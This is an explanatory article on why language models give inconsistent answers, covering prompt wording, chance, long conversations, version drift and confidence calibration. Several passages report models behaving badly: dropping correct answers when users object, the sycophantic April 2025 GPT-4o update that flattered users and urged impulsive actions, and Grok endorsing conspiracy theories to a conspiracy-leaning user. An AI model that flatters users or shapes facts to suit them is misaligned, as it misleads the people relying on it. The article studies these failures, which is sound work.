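The 36.4% does not measure prompt sensitivity in the sense used here. Only four of the ten prompts were minor variations of the basic one: a rephrasing, a formatting rule, a reordering and some spelling mistakes. Five others used deliberate strategies, such as assigning the model a highly creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas. A person given those instructions should answer differently.

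The figures for chance are more useful, because many studies of prompts run each one only once. Most users have already chosen a model, so variation between models no longer matters to them. Chance accounts for about 18% of the remaining variation in originality, but 69% of it in the number of ideas. Anyone who ran two prompts once each and compared the number of ideas would mostly be measuring chance. Averaging ten runs per prompt would cut that 69% to about 18%.

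Some of the variation comes from particular pairings of prompt and model, so a prompt that helps one model may do little for another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) found the same with instructions that developers add because they seem harmless. Commey tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks with 30 cases each. When generic rules were added after the user's prompt, the number of cases Qwen passed fell from 26 to 9 on answering from supplied documents but rose from 4 to 22 on extracting data in a strict format. Llama went from 19 to 22 on the document task, a difference that could easily be chance. With a longer set of system instructions, Qwen passed all 30 extraction cases and Llama went from 0 to 28, but each model passed only 16 cases on the document task.

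Commey's program checked the document answers for citation markers and expected terms, so some of Qwen's failures may have been right answers in the wrong form. But a missing citation is still a failure for a product that has to show its sources. The experiment used two small models and ran each case once, so it can't show how common such setbacks are, but a drop from 26 to 9 is too large to be explained by the small number of cases.

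### Long conversations and irrelevant text

Users often give their instructions a piece at a time. By the last message, the model has the same information it would have had from one complete request, so its answer should not change. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving math problems, into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39%.

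Laban and colleagues also sent all the pieces together in one message, to check whether splitting the instruction had lost some of its meaning. Performance was about 95% of what it had been with the original instruction, so the larger drop in multi-turn conversations came mainly from spreading the pieces over several turns.

They repeated each conversation ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less reliable. They measured ability by the score at the 90th percentile, roughly what a model achieves on a good run, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. If a model's good runs had scored 90 and its bad runs 65, changes of that size would lower those scores to 76 and 23. The models could still do most of the tasks, but the user could be much less sure of getting a good run.

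Laban and colleagues trace this to models that attempt a full answer before they have the information they need and then build on that answer. If someone asks how long they have to appeal, a model might answer 28 days. When the person then mentions that the letter is dated 2 March, the model is likely to build on its first answer and give 30 March as the deadline, whereas a good clerk would have asked about the letter before answering. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to gather all the requirements into one message, then start a new conversation with that message. The 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so the effect may differ in size now, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

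Irrelevant text can also lead models to wrong answers. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues took school math problems and added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%. In a problem about counting kiwis, the added clause mentioned that five of the fruit were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. A pupil might also wonder why the teacher had mentioned the small ones, since people normally assume that a detail is there for a reason, but a competent person would still count them.

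A model's answer can depend on where the relevant information appears in the input, as well as on how much irrelevant material surrounds it. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and up to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle of a long set, GPT-3.5 did worse than it had with no documents. Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones accept far longer inputs. Still, a person who attaches a whole folder to ask about one deadline gives the model many other dates that can affect its answer.

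According to *Playing with the dials of belief*, an article on how AI may influence what people believe, longer conversations also strengthen "mirroring", a model's tendency to align with the user's framing and language from turn to turn. Mirroring includes sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right.

### When the user objects

An answer can still be likely to be right after a user objects to it without giving a reason. Suppose a model is right on 90 out of 100 questions, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. They object to six wrong answers and 18 right ones, so an answer that draws an objection is still right 75% of the time. A competent person would check the answer, perhaps sound less sure, and keep it. Changing it would be the better choice only if users were more than nine times as likely to object to a wrong answer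 as to a right one. If the same person repeats the objection without a reason, the repetition adds almost no evidence, because it comes from the same belief.

Models often change their answers when a user repeats a false statement or argues for it. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes a test of seven models in long conversations. The researchers repeated false statements to see whether a model would come to affirm them, used increasingly argumentative prompts, and gave the models a second chance to correct their errors. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement in one conversation (the researchers call this reverberation), so the answer a user takes away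 depends on when they stop asking.

DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers could not reliably interpret. Its rank may therefore reflect the scoring more than how persuadable the model is. All seven models are also old, with the newest, DeepSeek-R1, dating from January 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes more recent tests from the UNESCO and UCL report. The researchers first obtained factual answers from 15 models, then repeatedly disagreed with them. Every model eventually adopted some of the user's incorrect views. InternetUA reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points across the 15 models, and that when a model came to agree with a wrong position, it did so at the first objection about 80% of the time. If that proportion applies to the whole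 fall, the first objection lowered accuracy by about 25 to 28 points, and all the later ones together lowered it by only six or seven.

As Bot Mutiny points out, a model counts toward "every model" if it changes even some of its answers. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly. The fall can't be meaningfully subtracted from that figure, because the report's experiments used different tasks and different sets of models.

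A test that challenges only right answers also can't show whether a model will correct its mistakes. It counts every change as an error, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. The Arizona team measured corrections too. Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they had a second opportunity. But a model that reversed its answer whenever anyone questioned it could do equally well on this measure. A test must raise the same objection to both right and wrong answers to show whether a model is responding to the facts or to the disagreement.

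Models do not always give way to a user's false belief. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on eleven vaccine myths with two descriptions of the user, one of which presented the user as a convinced believer in the myth. All the models rejected every myth under both descriptions, although their replies to the believer were more complex and harder to read. These myths are widely documented, and the models' training text probably contains many rebuttals of them, which would fit the Arizona finding that models are less easily misled on familiar topics. The believer also stated a view without pressing it over several turns.

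A model may change the facts it gives to suit a user, even one who has expressed no opinion on the subject. In December 2025 the campaign group Global Witness tested chatbots with two invented users, one with conventional scientific beliefs and one more inclined to conspiracy theories. Neither revealed any view about the climate, according to Radio Free (2025). Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, endorsed conspiracy theories to the second user and offered ways to be more inflammatory on social media. A competent person might choose different examples or a different tone to suit a listener, but would have no grounds for giving a different account of the evidence. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) notes that other people can't see a chatbot's replies, so neither user could have known that the other had received a different answer.

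## Different answers after the model is updated

Version drift is a change in behavior between two versions of a model or of the product around it. Suppose the person with the tribunal letter asks for the deadline and gets 23 March, then asks again a week later and gets 30 March. An update in between might explain the change, but so might chance, because an unchanged model could also give both dates. To find out which, we need to know what the provider changed and how often the old version would have given 30 March.

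### What the provider can change

The simplest case is an announced new version. A company using GPT-5.4 can compare it with GPT-5.5, then switch by changing the model name in its software. If the company uses an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer version, the provider makes the switch. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 through an alias, which Kirgis and colleagues ran twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the model's mix of helpful and harmful behavior had reversed by the second run.

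On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI put newly trained weights behind the name "GPT-4o" in the ChatGPT app. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the change. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

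Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the hidden instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about a day. Someone who asked GPT-4o the same question throughout that week could have received answers from the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with different instructions, and then the old weights again.

A change to the hidden instructions can also cause the problem. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic told the model in Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added this instruction on 16 April 2026, after several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

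Two other changes had already affected the same tool. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks. From 26 March, once a session had been idle for an hour, a bug discarded the model's earlier thinking on every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. None of this affected developers who called the models directly from their own software, so two people using Opus 4.6 on the same day could have had noticeably different results from the same weights.

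In a serving fault, the weights and instructions stay the same but the servers run the model incorrectly. The misrouted requests of August 2025 were one example, and Anthropic found two more faults that month. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The other could remove the most likely token from consideration. In the tribunal example, losing "23" would leave "30" with a probability of 73% and "16" with 27%, so the right date could not appear. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

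### Behavior and ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made version drift widely known. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, which have smaller factors, the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes and zero on a list of composites. The apparent collapse in ability was therefore a change in which answer the model gave when it guessed. Narayanan and Kapoor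 argued more generally that a model's behavior on a given prompt can change a great deal while its capability, meaning what it can do when prompted well, stays the same.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and reported that accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer scores about 50% on a list of half primes and half composites, so the June score fits the reply well. The March score is harder to explain by a habit of giving one answer, and the model may really have become worse on that particular prompt.

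The same paper reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, and the test did not remove them. The paper compared two dated snapshots, although *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the fall as having happened without any version change. A developer who stayed on the March snapshot would have avoided the fall, but moving to the June snapshot would have broken software that expected bare code, however good the model's code was.

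A model's judgements can change even more than its factual answers. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using the same form and prompt. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Claude Opus 4.6. On 60 papers, it fell by 53 points between two Gemini versions. No paper moved from reject to accept. When the same version was run again on a sample of 24 papers, between one and five switched between accept and reject, so chance cannot account for the difference.

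Much of the shift came from the content of the reviews. After the reviews were rewritten in a neutral style, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A separate model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the newer version's criticisms and 87% of the older one's, so the newer version was not simply inventing faults. The two versions also ranked the papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. A conference that had based its acceptance threshold on the older version's scores would have had to reset it.

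Guo also replaced Claude Code's hidden instructions with a single line. The share of papers that Opus 4.6 accepted fell from 82% to 57%, while all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings stayed the same. The effect of hidden instructions can therefore depend on the model version.

Successive updates can shift a model's answers in opposite directions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that grade essays and found that their agreement with human graders changed clearly in four of five updates. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

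### Counting the answers that flip

A negative flip is a question that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong. If a company tests both versions on 1,000 questions, accuracy could rise from 80% to 82% even though 50 answers flip from right to wrong.

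| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The new version lost 50 correct answers but ended up 20 ahead, so it must have gained 70. The negative flip rate is 50 out of 800, or 6.25%. The average improved, but a user who relied on one of those 50 answers is worse off.

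Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a broader drift statistic, the probability that two consecutive versions give different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from those the system normally receives, and g is the outcome each version gives. If the outcomes are "right" and "wrong", the 50 losses and 70 gains make D 12%. Abbas and colleagues use broader types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. If both versions answered all 1,000 questions, D would then be zero, even though 120 answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They therefore recommend scoring correctness as well.

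Both measures also count random variation as change. Suppose a model always gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets the other 200 right half the time. If the company runs the same model twice, about 50 answers will go from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right. The company could therefore count 50 negative flips without having updated the model.

### Why each question needs many runs

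In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) separated real changes from chance by asking each question 50 times. They compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 items: 500 graduate-level questions, 100 olympiad math problems and 300 tests of whether a model follows precise instructions. They kept every setting the same except the model's name.

Suppose one version of a model gets a question right in 45 of 50 runs and the next version in only 30. Accuracy has really fallen, from about 90% to 60%. But if we ran each version once, we would see the answer go from right to wrong only 36% of the time. Both answers would be right or both wrong 58% of the time, and the new version would appear better 6% of the time.

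Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of items. To check this method, they pooled each item's 100 results from two versions, split them randomly into two groups of 50, and reran the analysis. They did this 1,000 times, and the analysis flagged no changes in at least 95% of the runs.

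| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Math | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Math | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
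| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Math | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made some items better and others worse on every test. The instruction-following score fell 3.9 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, almost entirely because of format. When Xu and Wu used a looser check that ignored surface differences in format, the fall was only 0.04 points. Someone reading the replies would hardly notice the change, but a program that needs an exact format would fail more often.

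Xu and Wu also picked one run per item at random to see what a single comparison would have shown. Across the nine rows of the table, 175 items appeared to go from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were reliably worse over 50 runs, and eight were reliably better. The single runs also missed 115 of the 202 items that were reliably worse.

These rates are probably higher than most users would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. They rejected MMLU-Pro, a popular set of exam questions, because only two of 30 sampled items met that condition. A question that both versions always answer correctly can't show a change.

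Testing models on too few items can mislead as much as testing them with too few runs. An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had become worse than Opus 4.6 at holding back advice, based on only four shared scenarios. With properly matched data, the comparison showed an improvement instead.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

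If a company could predict which answers an update would make worse, it could send those requests to a person or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in five updates of small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Some signs came from a single version, such as its token confidence, and others from comparing the two versions, such as how much lower a probability the old model gave the new model's answer.

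Each sign's score is how often it ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random answer that stayed right, so guessing would score 0.5. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the new version's low confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85. Comparisons between the versions added useful information more often on harder math and on code, where a program can look fluent and likely throughout but still fail when run. On these tasks, the best sign varied from one update to the next.

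The MMLU-Pro scores depend on knowing which answers the old version got right. Without that knowledge, they fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because models also have low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong, even though these are not flips.

Sending risky requests back to the old version can lose correct answers, because the old version is wrong on some questions that the new one gets right. In the example of 1,000 questions, sending back 100 at random would on average recover five correct answers and lose seven. Sheng and Lu tried sending back the riskiest 10% and highlighted three cases. Only one showed a clear net gain: 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 coding problems, or about three problems. They also picked the sign after seeing the results, which a company could not do in advance. And because they ran each model only once, at temperature zero, some of their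 flips may have been near-ties that changed with little real change in the model.

### "Same name, different output, so the provider changed the model"

Users often infer a silent update from a changed answer. To conclude that the provider replaced the weights behind a name, we need five premises:

1. Both sets of requests reached the model that the name refers to.
2. The rest of the input and the settings were the same, including hidden instructions.
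3. The outputs differed by more than repeated runs of an unchanged model would.
4. The servers ran the model correctly both times.
5. The software that sent the requests and scored the answers also worked correctly both times.

According to provider reports, the settings and instructions had changed in the Claude Code case, and the servers were at fault in August 2025. Willison comments in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints of declining quality often prove unfounded, but the fault he describes was real. It lasted 56.5 hours and came from a botched upgrade of the serving software.

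A change that looks like the result of an update could often be due to chance instead. Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models by hand in the web interface, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Most of the changes they found were in format. Opus 4.5, for instance, wrapped its output in extra data, while code for databases and logins stayed stable. They also report that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of an unannounced change to the infrastructure. But a model with a 20% chance of failing any run would still pass four in a row 41% of the time, and some of their other prompts passed in one run and failed in another with no update in between.

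*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a case that looks stronger. Liu used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge. An AI agent tried different strategies, such as solving a task step by step, and gave more weight to those whose answers GPT-4o preferred. Liu then measured how much practice on text tasks changed the agent's final weights on visual tasks. In May 2026 the average over eight runs was 1.176, and no run was below 0.73. In June the result was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concluded that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

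The difference is far too large to be chance, but the other premises are weak. Liu reached GPT-4o through api2d, a proxy service that passes requests on, so we can't be sure which model answered, or whether any did. The zeros are also suspicious. The agent picks its strategies partly at random, and in Liu's baseline even a judge that chose winners at random left the weights uneven. A judge with new preferences should therefore give a different number, not the same weights every time. A program that received no usable verdicts and never updated the weights would give exactly zero. Liu set aside another GPT-4o result of zero in the same paper as a data artifact. Exact zeros were also common with some other judges, so the fault may be in the program rather than the proxy.

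On 27 June Liu tested the same snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned in all ten runs, with averages of 1.254 and 1.007 for two versions of the procedure. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot before the June batch, it must have changed it back, or the two services must have reached different models. A fault in the June batch is a simpler explanation. Liu calls the DMXAPI test a replication on the official API in one place but writes elsewhere that no such replication was attempted, so it is uncertain which service the second test used. The raw replies from June, if Liu kept them, might settle the matter quickly.

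Kaplan's instrument shows what a sound test would include. Kaplan asks a model questions about a particular tendency, such as whether it accepts being shut down, and uses a second model to classify the answers. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, so this null test measures how much apparent drift noise alone can produce. Chen and colleagues reported a similar measurement in 2023, when answers from the same version differed on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

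Next, Kaplan creates changes of known size by training two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and checks that the instrument detects them. The instrument could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. Finally, when the instrument finds no change, it reports the largest change it could have missed. For example, if none of 100 randomly chosen questions changes, up to about 3% of all such questions could still have changed.

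When the model reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed until 90% of the advice it was trained on was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave answers that shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. This bears directly on premise 2, because a tester who compares two versions at different effort settings might miss real drift or see drift where there is none. Kaplan did not test any provider's updates, so the study offers a method but no estimate of how often silent changes happen.

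Liu could have run a null test by sending a second batch through the same proxy on the same day. Liu could also have deliberately substituted another model to see what a real change of judge looks like. Neither test would have been expensive, since the whole project cost about $44.

### Pinning a version and testing the next one

Customers can avoid most version drift for a time by pinning, which means requesting a snapshot instead of an alias. Most chat app users can't do this because the provider often chooses the model for them.

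Before moving to a new version, a company can run a regression set, a fixed collection of requests whose answers it knows how to check. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) argue that ordinary software testing needs to change because models answer differently from run to run and react to small changes in a prompt, and because many requests have no single correct answer. Abbas and colleagues recommend running a fresh set of requests alongside the fixed one, since the requests a system receives also change.

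Chishti and colleagues propose grouping the tests by what could go wrong and blocking an update if any group falls below its threshold. In their example, at least 95% of complex database programs must pass, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may fail a security check. This would catch a failure in one group that could be missed in an average across all tests. But a strict threshold can also block a model that hasn't changed. If each output has a 99% chance of being in the right format, a set of 50 will contain at least one failure about 40% of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. A company could first run the old version through the same tests several times to see how often it falls below the thresholds.

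Pinning a snapshot only postpones the switch to a newer version, because providers retire old snapshots. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, so a company that stays on one snapshot for a year may skip several versions. Skipping versions is not necessarily worse than taking each update. On Xu and Wu's 100 math problems, results changed reliably on 23 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and on 24 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 15 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because some changes cancelled out.

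Once the old version is retired, the company can no longer send risky requests back to it or rerun it to check whether a strange answer is new. It can only compare the new version with answers it has already saved. For this reason, Xu and Wu published all 135,000 of their responses, which others can rescore without the models. A company that saved only one answer per question would know one answer the old version gave, but not how often it gave that answer.

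## What a model's confidence is, and how far it matches accuracy

Suppose the person with the tribunal letter asks for the deadline and the model replies, "The last day to file is 30 March." The sentence expresses no doubt, but with the scores from the first example and a temperature of 1, the token "30" had a probability of only 24.5%. This is the answer's token confidence. If the person then asks how sure the model is, it might reply "about 85%", which is its stated confidence.

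A model generates its stated confidence, such as "85%", like any other text, and by then the conversation includes a firm sentence with a date. Training may bring the number closer to the truth, but no step copies it from the token confidence, which here is the probability of "30".

Token confidence measures how likely a particular wording is, which is not quite the chance that the answer is right. If a model split its probability evenly between "23 March" and "March 23", neither version could exceed 50%, even though the model never gave another date. Longer answers also need a rule for combining the probabilities of their tokens. If "30" has a probability of 24.5% and "March" follows it with 99%, multiplying them gives 24%. The geometric mean, which some researchers prefer because it doesn't penalize long answers, gives 49%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan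 and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which arises when a model thinks before answering. Once the working text has named an answer, the model is very likely to repeat it, however weak the grounds were.

How confident a model's wording sounds is even harder to score. In the same study, Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies in which models hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had set no rule for turning such phrases into numbers.

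### Ten answers, two measures

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. No single answer can show this, so researchers group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
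| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points, or 0.15.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If four of the 60% answers had been right instead of two, that group's gap would still be 20 points and the ECE would still be 15. But the model would be slightly underconfident overall, with an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 80%. Michael and colleagues therefore also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

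The Brier score skips the groups. It takes the difference between each answer's confidence f and its outcome o, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f_i − o_i)²

A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the ten answers in the table is 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225. Lower is better on both measures.

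Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers but states 60% confidence for every one. Six of the ten are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. But its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them. The first model's 90% answers were right twice as often as its 60% answers, so a user with time to check only five could start with the 60% answers.

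The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. A common measure of it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model's AUROC is 0.71 and the second's is 0.5, the same as guessing. The second model has the better ECE, but the first has a slightly better Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination (0.225 against 0.24, where lower is better).

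### Before and after post-training

Pre-training tends to produce good calibration, because a model predicts the next token best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites two early reports that post-training damages this calibration: *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023).

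Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in six recent open-weight models. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and compared each model's token probabilities for the four options with the right answers. On average, the versions with only pre-training had an accuracy of 68% and an ECE of 6 points, while the finished chat models had an accuracy of 73% and an ECE of 22 points. When the team ran the finished models without the chat format, the ECE was still 19 points, so most of the increase came from the training after pre-training. The increase varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 6 to 11 points in the largest Llama model and from 6 to 42 in the smallest Gemma model.

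Researchers have proposed several reasons why models are overconfident. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during post-training, often give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that training on human preferences leads a model to put nearly all its probability on one answer, even when others are plausible. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance probably add to the problem by rewarding guesses.

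In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that asking a post-trained model for its confidence gave better calibration than its token probabilities did. But stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that chat models with three to nine billion parameters report nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found values mostly above 90% in five models over 10,000 reasoning problems, although the models' accuracy differed widely. Confidence computed from a model's confidence in separate parts of the problem was lower. That makes sense, since five independent steps that each have a 95% chance of being right have only a 77% chance of all being right.

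### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using analyses they had preregistered, or committed to in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, except for the smallest model.

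Those tests differ in much more than difficulty, so the team built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and predicts the age at death. It then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the real probability, so nobody has to judge how hard a question is. For predictions within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. For predictions within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, while the real figure was 92.0%.

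The averages conceal a large difference between two groups of models:

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Growth of overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The groups were almost equally accurate, and no model could have averaged more than 56.8%, because lifespans are unpredictable. The last row shows how much overconfidence rises with each unit of difficulty. A value near 1 means that stated confidence barely changes with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.053.

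### How much of the pattern is arithmetic

Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones can arise without any bias toward certainty, partly because confidence can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the true chance of being right is 95%, an estimate can be 20 points too low but not 20 points too high, so errors on easy questions tend to lower average confidence. When the true chance is near 0%, errors tend to raise it.

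Noisy estimates produce the same pattern in the middle of the scale. Suppose three questions have true chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, and a model detects only half of each difference in difficulty, so it states 30%, 50% and 70%. Its average confidence matches its average accuracy, but it is 20 points overconfident on the hard question and 20 points underconfident on the easy one. The model that stated 60% for everything is the extreme case. Its ECE was zero, but sorting its questions by difficulty would show overconfidence on the hard ones and underconfidence on the easy ones. The pattern can therefore be a sign of poor discrimination in a model whose overall calibration is fine.

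Sorting questions by difficulty after seeing the results makes the problem worse. If a perfectly calibrated model states 70% confidence on ten questions and gets three wrong, those three will be classed as hard, and the model will look 70 points overconfident on them. LifeEval avoids this because its life tables fix the difficulty in advance.

Michael and colleagues accept that confidence is a noisy signal and that this explains part of their result. Noise of this kind narrows the range of stated confidence but leaves its average close to average accuracy. In their figures, the reasoning models' average confidence is within a point of their average accuracy, so this narrowing could explain nearly all of the remaining pattern. The chat models' average confidence is about 14 points above their average accuracy, and the narrowing can't explain that gap.

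### Current models on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. Models give an answer and a confidence for each question. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports the root-mean-square calibration error. This is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. The ten answers in the earlier table would score 15.8 instead of 15.

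When the exam first appeared, all the models had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80. In December 2026 the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces some of Scale's results as of May 2026. For comparison, the last column below gives the approximate error of a model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence every time.

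| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
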